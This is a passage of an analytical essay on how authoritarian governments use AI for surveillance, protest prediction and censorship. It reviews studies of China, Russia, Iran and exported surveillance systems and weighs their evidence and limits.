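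Local governments bought more of this technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases had barely risen beforehand, which suggests that officials were reacting to the unrest. But something else, such as fast economic growth, could have caused both, so the researchers also looked at unrest that the weather had helped to cause. They used a statistical procedure to find which combinations of 18 weather measurements best predicted unrest on days when people were also protesting elsewhere in China. A thunderstorm can keep people in one city from protesting, but it has no obvious connection with the police budget. Unrest linked to the weather in this way also led to more purchases.

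It is harder to find out whether the purchases worked. Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make the technology appear to cause protests. Dizikes (2023), in *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges*, a summary for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, quotes the researchers' admission that they "cannot directly estimate the effect". They estimated something narrower, which was whether weather that favours protest produced less unrest in prefectures that had already bought more AI. Leaving out the other terms, their main estimate is

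unrest = 0.92*W* − 0.23*WA*,

where *W* is how favourable the weather is to protest and *A* is the amount of security AI that the prefecture has already bought. Unrest, *W* and *A* are all in standard deviations from their averages. In a prefecture with an average amount of AI (*A* = 0), one standard deviation of protest weather raises unrest by 0.92. With one standard deviation more AI (*A* = 1), it raises unrest by only 0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69, which is a quarter less.

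Beraja and colleagues then tested other explanations for the result. AI bought by schools, hospitals and other non-security bodies made no detectable difference, which is evidence against the possibility that prefectures that buy AI are just better governed. Places with a history of unrest did not respond differently to the weather, and allowing for past police hiring changed almost nothing. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, but cameras combined with face recognition cut the effect of protest weather by about half, as one would expect if the software is what makes the footage useful.

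This is good evidence that face recognition suppresses some protest, but the researchers' summary that AI "does strengthen" political control goes further than the evidence. Although the weather is random, the amount of AI in a prefecture is not, and an unmeasured change in policing could have accompanied the purchases. Two of the four versions of the main estimate are statistically significant only at the looser of the usual thresholds. In the analysis of AI combined with cameras, prefectures with more of both had more unrest in average weather, and less only when the weather was clearly good for protest. This may be because officials tend to buy the technology after unrest, but the study still does not show an overall fall in protest.

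News reports are also an imperfect record of unrest in a country that censors its press. The researchers reply that Chinese censors have mostly tolerated reports of local unrest, that their own counts resemble Radio Free Asia's, and that they get similar results for protests, demands and threats, even though these differ in sensitivity. Censorship is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

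Protest in China has kept rising. Carrozza and colleagues cite the China Dissent Monitor, which counts protests, and conclude that there is a gap between the technology's promise and its visible results. The rise is compatible with Beraja and colleagues' finding, because they compare prefectures with each other in the same quarter, which removes any nationwide rise from their results. Unpaid wages and land seizures could push protest up everywhere while face recognition holds it down somewhat in the places that have the most of it, but nobody can observe how much protest there would have been without the cameras.

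A year after police departments bought AI, they were hiring significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is some of the most direct evidence that AI can replace people in a repressive apparatus. But it covers only new hires, and the police still needed staff to read what the software produced. It also leaves out the unpaid informants and grid attendants that Pei thinks the system depends on.

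The other half of the study examines what happened after a firm won its first contract from a security agency in a prefecture with recent unrest. Two years later, the firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. About half of the additional products were for commercial customers. Firms that won contracts from other public bodies in places with similar unrest gained less, so the benefit did not come merely from having a government customer. The researchers suggest that access to large amounts of police data helped. They found no sign that firms without contracts lost out.

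Winning a security contract also raised the chance that a firm would start exporting by 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points, a large rise given how few firms exported at all. Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, because an autocrat's purchases of AI to control unrest improve the AI, which then strengthens the autocrat. They add in a footnote that they do not think China owes its political stability primarily to AI, at least not yet. The study covers six years in which the regime was never in serious danger, so it provides little evidence about what would happen in a crisis.

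### More arrests and fewer public goods

A ruler who can identify his opponents may also treat everyone else differently. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) divides a ruler's opponents into radicals, who are likely to organise protests, and moderates, who might join them. A ruler who can't tell them apart does best to spend money on schools, welfare and other public goods. These don't win over the radicals, but they keep the moderates from joining protests, which need both groups. Once surveillance identifies the radicals, the ruler can save money by arresting them and spending less on everyone else.

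Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a national police system that began in 2001 with population databases and internet monitoring and later added street cameras. Counties completed it at different times, so he could compare changes in counties that had it with changes in those still waiting. Counties with the system spent more on public security and less on welfare and agriculture, and they took more political prisoners. This pattern held when he allowed for the possibility that the government had installed the system first where it expected trouble.

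The increase in security spending is evidence against the idea that surveillance saves money. It doesn't contradict the fall in police hiring that Beraja and colleagues found, because a department can hire fewer patrol officers and still spend more on equipment, detention and trials. Better information seems to have created more work for the people who make arrests.

Surveillance can also deter protest without any arrests, if people expect to be arrested. In his later study, Xu had more than 500 students at two Chinese universities read about digital surveillance, surveillance by human informers or no surveillance. Reading about either kind of surveillance made students less willing to speak out or protest, mainly because they expected fewer others to take part. This is the same mechanism as in Kuran's example of the ten protesters, but here it helps the government. Reading about informers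 also reduced the students' trust in each other and their belief in the government's legitimacy, while reading about digital surveillance reduced trust only slightly and had no clear effect on belief in the government's legitimacy.

Xu found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. In August 2015, explosions in the port of Tianjin killed 173 people, and the government sharply increased online surveillance and censorship. A national survey happened to be under way at the time. People interviewed just afterwards were less confident that they could speak freely or petition the government than those interviewed just before, but they trusted each other just as much.

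If Xu is right, cameras give a ruler the deterrence that the Stasi got from informers, with less of the social damage that Lichter and colleagues measured. But a few hundred students' statements about what they would do after reading a text are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, and the survey after the explosions covers only a short period. Carrozza and colleagues suspect that constant surveillance eventually erodes trust, which feeds the discontent that surveillance is supposed to contain. Nobody has yet studied a population under digital surveillance over as long a period as Lichter and colleagues studied the East Germans.

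### Cameras in Moscow and Iran

No study comparable to *AI-tocracy* exists for countries other than China. Beraja and colleagues mention that Russia also uses face recognition for political control and has some of the most accurate software. The European Court of Human Rights described one case in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found pictures of the journey on social media, identified him and arrested him in the metro a week later, probably with the help of face recognition cameras. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles.

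Police later used the cameras before protests as well. The Reuters journalist Lena Masri (2023) reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and found that cameras played an important part in the arrest of hundreds of protesters. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, police began stopping known activists in the metro on days when they might demonstrate. This takes few officers, since the cameras identify the activists and some officers are already on duty in the stations. The stops probably prevented some people from protesting, but Russia was also introducing long prison sentences for criticism of the war, and nobody has separated the two effects.

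In April 2023, Iran's police began using cameras to identify women who broke the law by appearing in public without a hijab, or headscarf. Amnesty International reported the police's own figures for the first two months: almost a million text-message warnings to women seen unveiled in cars, 133,174 messages ordering women not to use their cars for a set period, about 2,000 cars seized, and more than 4,000 repeat offenders referred to the courts.

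The police impounded one car for every 500 warnings, partly by design, since a first offence brought only a warning. Many women went on appearing unveiled, and in December 2024 the authorities shelved a harsher hijab law that parliament had passed. The cameras also did not prevent the nationwide uprising of January 2026. The police could easily detect offences, and could trace a car's owner from its number plate without face recognition, but there were far more offenders than they were willing or able to punish. Police in Moscow, by contrast, were looking for few enough activists that they could realistically detain them.

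### The export market

Governments that can't build such systems can buy them. *Digital Hopes, Real Power* (Hamid, 2026) traces much of the demand to the Arab uprisings of 2011, after which governments in the region paid foreign companies to set up monitoring centres that could block tens of thousands of websites and analyse social media on a large scale. Chinese firms are now major suppliers, though Xu also lists Israel, the United States and the United Kingdom as sources of the technology.

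Most of these sales are secret, but 100,000 internal documents leaked from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company, in 2024. Journalists and human rights groups studied the documents for almost a year and, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025), found that Geedge had sold several autocracies a set of tools similar to the Great Firewall, the system China uses to filter its internet.

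By June 2026, Carrozza and colleagues had seen interest in Chinese systems from Myanmar's military government and more democratic countries, including Indonesia, the Philippines and Sri Lanka. They think exports may matter most in countries that are still becoming autocratic. China spent decades building its network of neighbourhood committees and local officials before adding technology to it, but a government without such a network can now buy a finished package of cameras and software.

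If Pei is right, however, that government is buying the less important half of a surveillance system. A camera network without informants, grid attendants and obedient university administrators would produce many alerts but have few people to follow them up. The reports on exports record who bought what but rarely what happened to protest afterwards, so they can't be used to decide between these views. They better support Carrozza and colleagues' warning that a system may outlast the government that bought it. In March 2026, DFRLab's *Digital Authoritarianism* series reported that Venezuela's surveillance infrastructure was still fully operational after a change of leader. Someone who takes power may therefore inherit a means of control that others spent years installing.

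### Does AI remove the need for people or move it to enforcement?

Today's AI has mainly reduced the labour needed to collect and sort information. States still need people to visit, detain or guard those they target, and automated sorting can add to that work by producing more names.

How much it adds depends on what the government does with the names. Pei estimates that Chinese surveillance programmes cover a little under 1 percent of the population, and he told Cheung that a rise to 2 percent could overwhelm the system. One percent is about 14 million people. If two officers each spent an hour a month with every person on the list, the visits would take 28 million hours a month, or the full working time of about 175,000 officers. Doubling the list would take another 175,000, which would strain a force of 2 million but not overwhelm it. Imprisoning 14 million people would take far more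 staff, about 1.4 million guards at one for every ten prisoners. These ratios are invented, but they suggest that a state can watch and warn a large minority with its existing police but can't imprison that many people. False alarms would add to the work, because officers would also have to visit people who had no intention of protesting.

The November 2022 protests against China's COVID-19 lockdowns were the closest thing to a test of whether surveillance prevents protest. Thousands of people protested in several cities despite the cameras. Pei attributes the slow response partly to the protests starting on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty and those in Shanghai had to wait for instructions from Beijing. The cameras were presumably working, but officials still had to decide how to respond. AI that could make those decisions itself might have reacted within minutes, though people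 would still have been needed to clear the streets.

States have two ways around this limit, and the first is to punish people remotely. Weber describes how software could cancel a dissident's train ticket, block payments for transport or stop a car from starting, without an official visiting the dissident. He imagines a system that does this to everyone who attended a protest, with officials stepping in only when something unusual happens. Most of that scenario is still hypothetical, but it needs no great advance in robotics. It would work best against people who depend on a few digital services that the government controls. It might also anger people who had been indifferent, because mistakes would be easy to make on a large scale.

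The other way is to automate the work of police officers. In March 2025, police in Hangzhou introduced a humanoid robot that patrols alongside drones and four-legged machines. Weber expects robots to make arrests eventually. For now they are only allowed to identify suspicious behaviour and guide people, and the police describe them as "digital assistants, not digital deciders".

The findings about enforcement would therefore not apply to a state whose machines could make arrests. Iran's police could have seized far more cars if they had been able to order the cars to drive to the pound, and Xinjiang's government would have had less need to advertise for guards if machines could do the guarding. It is less clear whether AI could replace informants. Pei values them because they hear what people say in private and because nobody can identify them, and an AI that people talk to every day might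 do the same job. No government has yet tried to control a restive population without large numbers of police, so there is no record of how citizens would respond.

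## Predicting dissent, false alarms and missing information

A police force that can detain only a small part of the population has to choose its targets, and a ruler would like it to choose them before they act. Software that tries to predict who will cause trouble can mark a harmless person as a threat (a false alarm, or false positive) or clear someone who is a threat (a miss, or false negative). In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that these mistakes make a perfect police state mathematically impossible, however good AI becomes. Part of their argument is sound, but better AI could reduce false alarms much more than they allow.

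### The calibration dilemma

Prediction software typically gives each person a risk score, and someone has to set the score at which the police act. With a low threshold, the police catch more opponents but also more harmless people, who may turn against the government as a result. A high threshold reduces these false alarms, but the police miss more opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this choice the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

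Software that filters text has the same problem. Jennifer Pan told Truex that she once asked DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, about visiting a section of the Great Wall. The conversation touched on Mao Zedong, and the whole chat vanished, including the ticket information she wanted.

Choosing a threshold is hard mainly because real threats are rare. In one of Anastasopoulos and Lian's examples, one person in 10,000 is a threat and the software is 99 percent accurate. Suppose this means it flags 99 percent of threats and clears 99 percent of everyone else. A city of a million people contains 100 threats, and the software flags 99 of them. It also flags 1 percent of the 999,900 harmless people, or 9,999. Of the 10,098 people flagged, fewer than one in a hundred is a threat.

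In general, the share of the list that consists of real threats is

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*),

where *b* is the share of the population who are threats, *s* is the share of threats that the software flags, and *f* is the share of harmless people that it flags. When *b* is one in 10,000, half the list will be real threats only if *f* is also about one in 10,000. An error rate of 1 percent sounds low, but it is a hundred times too high.

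The same test would flag about 14 million of China's 1.4 billion people, nearly all of them harmless. Pei estimates that Chinese surveillance programmes already cover about that many. A state could therefore still use a list full of false alarms to decide whom to watch, though the list would be a poor guide to whom to imprison.

Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works much better when the police already have a suspect and only need to find or identify that person. For example, the Moscow police used metro cameras to stop activists they had already decided to look for. The calibration dilemma is worst when a government searches millions of ordinary people for opponents it doesn't yet know about.

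### What a second check does to the arithmetic

Anastasopoulos and Lian's claim that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events" holds for a fixed error rate. But better software can lower the error rate, and a state can also check people more than once, as doctors do when they follow a cheap first test for a rare disease with a second one.

Suppose the police give the 10,098 people on the list a second test that is as accurate as the first and independent of it. It would correctly flag 98 of the 99 threats and wrongly flag 100 of the 9,999 harmless people. Each further test of this kind would remove 99 percent of the remaining false alarms and only 1 percent of the remaining threats.

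| Independent checks | Threats on the list | Harmless people on the list | Share of the list who are threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 2 | 98 | 100 | 49% |
| 3 | 97 | 1 | 99% |

Anastasopoulos and Lian consider having humans verify the alarms, but object that alerts pile up faster than analysts can read them. They are right about human analysts. If an analyst needed a day to go through each person's messages, movements and contacts, the 14 million files from a scan of China would keep about 56,000 analysts busy for a year.

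AI agents that could do the same work would remove most of the bottleneck. Even at a hypothetical price of $100 a file, the review would cost $1.4 billion. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) cites a Taiwanese institute's estimate that China spent $198.5 billion on domestic stability in 2019. The review would add less than 1 percent to that amount.

This calculation depends heavily on the checks being independent. Two AI models that read the same records will often make the same mistakes. Suppose that a tenth of the false alarms, about 1,000 people, have something in their records that would mislead any analyst, such as a phone they share with an activist brother. The second check clears nearly all of the other 9,000 but none of these 1,000, leaving about 1,090 harmless people alongside the 98 threats. No number of further checks on the same records will bring the false alarms below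 1,000. That would take new evidence, perhaps from an informant or a home visit like those officials made in Xinjiang.

The checks also have to be accurate. Anastasopoulos and Lian chose 99 percent as an illustration, and software that predicts political behaviour may be much less accurate. If each test is 90 percent accurate for both real threats and harmless people, the police need four independent checks to reduce the false alarms to 100, and those checks also clear 34 of the 100 real threats. Experienced organisers are probably overrepresented among those 34, because they take the most trouble to look harmless.

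Better AI can therefore reduce both false alarms and misses, but the state still has to trade one off against the other. How much AI can reduce them depends on whether the state has enough separate sources of evidence about each person.

### Why a ruler may accept false alarms

A ruler may not need an accurate list. In the example, police who acted after a single check would mistreat 101 harmless people for every threat they caught. This is still worthwhile for the ruler if missing a threat would harm him more than 101 times as much as mistreating a harmless person. He might well believe that of someone who could organise an uprising. The calculation also depends on how the police treat people on the list, since a warning by text message causes much less anger than a prison sentence.

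Pan told Truex that Chinese officials have incentives to tolerate many false alarms to avoid any misses, and have therefore tolerated mass internment. The most repressive rulers in Gehlbach and colleagues' model also accept false alarms when they mobilise against challenges that may not exist. Beraja and colleagues found evidence that face recognition reduced unrest, which also suggests that a tool can be useful to a government despite its mistakes.

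But false alarms can weaken deterrence. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that people learn from false alarms that obedience doesn't guarantee safety. Someone who expects the police to treat them as an opponent anyway has less to lose by becoming one. Pan thinks a backlash depends on how many people the surveillance harms. She doesn't expect much opposition if surveillance reduces street crime and most people never encounter its political uses.

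Molly Roberts said in the same interview that more accurate surveillance might cause less backlash and so become stronger. This is a serious reason to doubt that the dilemma will always protect citizens. A government now has to choose between angering many people and missing its opponents, but with better AI it might anger fewer people and also miss fewer opponents.

### Yang's experiment on self-censorship

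A test is usually only as good as the examples it was trained on, and repression makes good examples scarce. An early study of this problem, *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021), compared language software trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese online encyclopedia, with software trained on the uncensored Chinese Wikipedia. The two versions associated very different adjectives with democracy, freedom and collective action. *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024) notes that Baidu Baike has over 27 million entries and Chinese Wikipedia only 1.3 million, so developers who want a lot of Chinese text will tend to use the censored source.

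Yang then asked whether censorship makes AI worse at censorship. People who fear punishment don't post what they think, so an AI system trained on their posts has few examples of what it is supposed to catch. Yang first called this problem the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", in an abstract that the blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), and later the "authoritarian data problem".

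Cory Doctorow describes the experiment in Pluralistic's *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships*. Yang collected 10 million Chinese social media posts from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, before the government required companies to censor certain posts about it. He also obtained the model that a Chinese social media company used to decide which posts to block, and used it to identify which of the 10 million posts the company would now remove. He could then simulate users who hid their views to varying degrees, and measure how well AI performed when it learned only from the distorted posts.

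The more the simulated users hid their views, the less accurate the AI became. It did worst in a simulated crisis, when users suddenly wrote what they thought and their posts no longer resembled the training data. Farrell (2023) reports in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that adding more self-censored posts barely improved its accuracy. Posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter helped much more, because the writers had less reason to hold back. Yang concludes that the free world can, ironically, help autocrats censor. But according to Pluralistic, even the model with the Twitter data remained far less accurate than one trained on the full set of undistorted posts.

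Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, says foreign data has limited value because the language differs. People on Chinese platforms use puns, homophones and euphemisms that may never appear on Twitter, and foreign workers hired to label posts would struggle to understand them. He advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write plainly, to avoid giving censors examples of coded speech.

The experiment is good evidence that a classifier trained on frightened people's posts will have blind spots, and that these matter most in a crisis. Two things limit how far the result generalizes. The early pandemic posts are an imperfect picture of what people thought, because the people who wrote them had already lived with censorship for decades. The experiment also relied on one company's model to identify sensitive posts, and that model presumably made mistakes.

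The result applies less clearly to advanced AI. A classifier of the kind Yang tested needs examples of forbidden posts, whereas a current language model has been trained on a huge range of text and can follow a written instruction to remove criticism of a lockdown. Yang argues that better algorithms, more computing power and more data will not solve the authoritarian data problem. For censorship, this seems too pessimistic about the technology, because the model only has to understand a post that has already been written. His argument is stronger when the ruler wants to know what silent people think, because even a perfect model cannot read complaints that nobody has written down.

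### Rulers who believe their own data

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, claim that AI could make an autocrat more deluded. They were responding to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had suggested in 2018 that AI could turn the concentration of information from a dictatorship's weakness into its main advantage. They argue that a ruler's ideology influences which data officials collect and what engineers design a model to find, so the model's output tends to confirm what the ruler already believed. Officials who falsify reports introduce more errors. Democracies have biased models too, but their citizens can protest publicly about them, which gives officials a chance to correct the models.

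The police might train a model on arrest records to identify dissidents. It would learn to pick out the kind of people they had already arrested, who may not be the people most opposed to the government. If the police then acted on its predictions, they would make more arrests of the same kind and add them to the records.

Pluralistic describes an American experiment that shows how such a loop can work. Kristian Lum and William Isaac gave PredPol, a predictive policing program, data on drug arrests in Oakland, California, from 2010 and used it to predict where drug use would occur in 2011. The program recommended sending police to a mostly Black, working-class neighbourhood, although survey data indicated that people used drugs all over the city. When the researchers simulated the resulting arrests and fed them back into the program, it recommended the same neighbourhood more strongly.

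The experiment shows that the loop is possible, but it was about drugs in a democracy. Farrell himself later called the 2022 arguments "plausibility claims" and welcomed Yang's work as a test of a similar idea. But Yang tested whether AI can recognise sensitive posts, not whether rulers believe its output or make worse decisions as a result.

Rulers also know that their information is poor. Farrell mentions that they run opinion polls that only officials can see and set up petition systems to find out what people want. AI could make such polls much cheaper, though respondents would have the same reasons to lie to a machine as to a government interviewer. Rulers may also be able to stay in power without good information. A commenter on Farrell's essay objected that the Chinese Communist Party has held power since 1949 without especially good data on what its subjects think. And a ruler who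 mainly wants to intimidate a particular minority can use a biased model even if it is wrong about who opposes him.

### Health codes, the Henan depositors and the White Paper protests

During the pandemic, China applied a threshold on a huge scale through health code software, which gave each person a green, yellow or red status. That status could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter public places or even leave home. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a sensitive system that produced many false alarms. People received red codes and had to quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. Errors in phone location data caused some of the early cases.

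In 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province tried to withdraw their money after a corruption scandal. Local officials reportedly turned some depositors' health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. Depositors still protested that July, and the protest ended in violence.

In the Henan case, officials knew whom they wanted to stop and lied about those people's health. More accurate software would not have prevented this, and might have made the lie more believable. The case is therefore not an example of the calibration dilemma, although Anastasopoulos and Lian treat it as one. It shows that a government can turn a public health system into one for remote punishment without building anything new. It also shows a drawback of doing so, since the depositors could tell that their red codes had nothing to do with a virus.

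Anger about the lockdowns grew over the following months. In October 2022, banners attacking the country's "dictator" appeared on Sitong Bridge in Beijing. The next month, people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper in what became known as the White Paper protests. On 7 December, the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of the COVID-19 rules since the pandemic began. It also detained or pressured some of the protesters and suppressed public discussion of the protests.

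This is Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example of "threshold whiplash", a cycle in which a government tightens control, provokes a backlash and abruptly loosens it. The sequence fits, but most of the anger was about lockdowns that confined whole neighbourhoods, which officials can order without predicting anything about individuals. Pan's explanation to Truex was that the restrictions had begun to affect the daily lives of a large share of the population. The lockdowns were also damaging the economy, and the Omicron variant had made the virus much harder to contain. Nobody can say how much the protests contributed to the reversal, let alone how much the software errors did.

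Better software might have helped the government. If the health code had identified infected people accurately, officials could have confined fewer healthy people, and fewer people would have had a reason to protest.

The blank paper is stronger evidence of a limit on AI. It gave a text filter no forbidden words to find, and Law cites it as proof that the government can be slow to react to a new form of dissent. He argues that AI cannot censor ideas it has never read. But thousands of strangers understood the blank sheets without explanation, and they had never seen that protest before either. An AI system that understood politics as well as they did could probably have recognised a crowd holding blank paper as a protest. Dissent meant to attract strangers has to be easy to understand, which makes it vulnerable to a capable censor. A code known only to a few friends is safer but can't draw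 a large crowd.

### Limits that better AI would leave in place

Citizens also adapt to surveillance, as Roberts expected. A model trained on last month's behaviour therefore goes out of date, which Anastasopoulos and Lian explain with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

This part of their argument doesn't depend on rarity or on weak models, but it doesn't guarantee that citizens stay ahead of the state. Someone who leaves their phone at home escapes tracking, but the sudden absence of a signal may itself look suspicious. Frequent retraining would help models catch up with changes in behaviour, and AI that could interpret unfamiliar behaviour would need fewer past examples. Hiding would still protect people who could keep their opinions out of every record the state can read, but their number would depend on how much of private life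 the state could observe.

Some of the information a ruler wants does not exist yet. If people don't know their own thresholds for joining a protest, as Kuran's theory allows, even a machine that could read their present opinions might fail to predict an uprising. The ruler could learn from it that the country was volatile, but not when the protests would start.

A government can still benefit from being thought to know more than it does. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. People who believe that AI detects everything will censor themselves without any effort by the police. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect the effect to fade as people see the systems fail, as they did when women in Tehran kept appearing unveiled in front of the cameras. They recommend publicising such failures.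 This works only while failures are common, because people would be right to fear AI that was accurate enough to fail rarely.

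## Censorship and internet shutdowns

A government can frighten people into silence only if its threats are credible, and it can't credibly threaten everyone with an internet connection. Molly Roberts's *Censored* (2018) distinguishes fear from two less visible means of censorship, friction and flooding. Friction makes information harder to reach, for example by blocking or slowing a website, deleting posts or rearranging search results. Flooding distracts people with other posts and is closer to propaganda.

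In The Monkey Cage's *China is weaponizing online distraction* (2018), Roberts explains that the Chinese government uses fear mainly on influential people such as journalists and activists. For most of the public it prefers friction, because internet users are impatient and a small inconvenience can change what they read. Friction is also easy to overlook, whereas people who notice obvious censorship learn that the government is hiding something and may go looking for it.

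A virtual private network (VPN) gets around China's Great Firewall by routing a connection through a computer abroad, and VPNs were not very hard to obtain in the 2010s. Yet Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, estimated that only about 160,000 people a day posted on Twitter from mainland China in 2014, or 0.026 percent of internet users there. In Hong Kong, where Twitter was not blocked, the share was about 1.7 percent, or 65 times as high.

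Blocking news websites can also put publishers out of business. In May 2017, Egyptian internet providers blocked 21 news websites, and by 2021 they had blocked 64 of 145 Egyptian outlets. The blocked sites lost an average of 54 percent of their worldwide traffic in the first month. The loss inside Egypt was probably larger, since readers abroad could still open the sites. Outlets with similar views that stayed online did not gain many readers, so most of the lost audience seems to have gone without similar coverage. Blocked outlets were also 27 percentage points more likely to have stopped publishing by 2021 than comparable unblocked outlets. Lost advertising income could explain this, but some editors also feared arrest, and the government may have picked outlets that were already struggling.

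### What Chinese censors delete

*How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) studies what the Chinese government most wants to suppress, using social media posts collected before censors could remove them. Software downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011 and repeatedly checked whether they were still online. The main sample contained about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game. Censors deleted about 13 percent of all posts, usually within a day.

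The researchers tested whether censors were removing criticism of the state or anything that could help people act together, whatever it said about the state. They found 87 bursts of online discussion, identified the event behind each one, and compared the share of posts deleted during the burst with the share deleted at other times. When the event was a protest or something else that could lead to collective action, the share rose by an average of 27 percentage points. It fell by 1 point for government policies and by 4 points for other news. During the collective action events, censors deleted posts that supported the government as well as posts that attacked it. Their only other main targets were pornography and criticism of the censors.

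Panic buying of salt in Zhejiang province was one of the most heavily censored events. It began after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, when a rumour spread that iodine in salt protects against radiation. The rumour had nothing to do with the government, but it led a crowd of people to do the same thing without official direction. Censors on a local website also deleted every post in support of Chen Fei, an environmental campaigner, even though the central government supported him. They probably did so because he had a record of organising people.

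This method could not detect posts that websites had held back before publication. For *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) therefore wrote 1,200 posts and submitted them from two accounts on each of 100 Chinese sites between April and July 2013. They randomly assigned each account to support or criticise the government on a current protest, and to take the opposite side on an unrelated policy or scandal. Posts about the four collective action events were roughly 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be censored than posts about other events. Whether a post supported or criticised the government made no detectable difference.

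King and colleagues think the Chinese government tolerates criticism because leaders can learn from it which local officials are making people angry, which they might not otherwise know. Complaints also show discontented people that they are not alone, but Chinese leaders apparently considered the information worth that risk.

Chinese censors may tolerate less now than they once did. In September 2025, microphones at a military parade picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. According to Law, Chinese platforms suppressed discussion of the remarks, and a WeChat user found that a private joke about Xi and immortality never reached the colleague he had sent it to. The joke had no obvious connection with collective action, and King and colleagues had found in 2013 that criticism of top leaders stayed online. A single episode can't establish how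 far the rules have changed, but it is a reason not to assume that findings from 2011 and 2013 describe Chinese censorship in 2026.

### Why few people look for blocked information

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested what happens when the friction disappears. Between 2015 and 2017, they gave randomly chosen university students in Beijing 18 months of free access to a tool for bypassing the Great Firewall. Nearly half never used it. Among students who received only the tool, fewer than 5 percent used it to read foreign news, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*

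Over four months, other students also received newsletters about foreign news sites, followed by news quizzes with small cash prizes. Their reading of the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading foreign news after the prizes stopped. About 23 percent of the newly exposed students later paid to keep their access. They knew more about censored events, were more pessimistic about the economy and had less trust in the government. Chen and Yang doubt that fear had kept the students from reading foreign news, since a few months of quizzes created a lasting habit. They think the students had underestimated the value of news they had never seen.

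The news did not spread far beyond the students who read it. If a student actively read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. Suppose 5 students in 100 read about an event and each shares a room with three students who did not. The readers would inform only about two more people (5 × 3 × 0.127 ≈ 1.9). This estimate leaves out friends in other rooms and people who pass the news on again, but Chen and Yang reached a similar conclusion with a fuller model. They calculated that China's censorship could survive even if many more students had free access, but that encouraging all of them to read foreign news would eventually inform the whole student population.

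The experiment measured what students knew, believed and said they intended to do, but not whether they protested. Within those limits, it indicates that a firewall can work well even if people could bypass it, as long as they have no particular reason to.

Blocking a popular site can give people a reason to evade censorship. On 29 September 2014, three days after protests began in Hong Kong, China blocked Instagram. Its users mostly shared photos, and many wanted to continue. In Hobbs and Roberts's sample of posts tagged with a location in mainland China, the number of people posting each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376. The 53 percent who remained now needed a VPN, which also gave them access to every other blocked site. Downloads of Twitter and Facebook rose, and some people who had shown no interest in politics began to follow activists and read blocked political pages on Wikipedia.

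Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect, and it doesn't depend on anger or curiosity about censorship. Instagram lost about half its users in China. Hobbs and Roberts estimate very roughly that 16 million people evaded the firewall to stay on the site, assuming that 5 percent of Chinese internet users had been on it.

Chen and Yang's students ignored foreign news even when they had a tool for reaching it, whereas some of the Instagram users went on to political pages. These results are compatible, because a small share of several million newcomers is enough to change the readership of a Wikipedia page, and the Hong Kong protests gave them something to look up. *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) found that the pandemic also led more people to bypass the firewall, because people follow the news more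 closely in a crisis. Friction therefore seems to deter fewer people in a crisis, when a ruler has most to fear from banned information. A government can limit circumvention by blocking sites before people depend on them and by making sure that good domestic substitutes exist.

### From human censors to language models

The Chinese state delegates much of its censorship to internet companies, which it can fine or close if they fail to censor. In 2013, King and colleagues reported that a single site could employ up to 1,000 censors, and that the government had another 20,000 to 50,000 internet police and monitors. For their 2014 study, they set up a social media site in China and asked the software company's support staff how to censor it. The staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. From this the researchers estimated that companies employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors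 nationwide.

Companies needed so many people because their software was poor. Two-thirds of the sites in the experiment automatically held some posts for review, usually because of keywords, and 63 percent of the held posts never appeared. But King and colleagues found that this review barely distinguished posts about collective action from posts on other subjects. It even stopped slightly more posts that supported the government than posts that criticised it, since supporters and critics use many of the same political words. Human censors corrected the results. After riots in Zengcheng, for instance, they had to separate posts about the riots from posts about the local lychee harvest.

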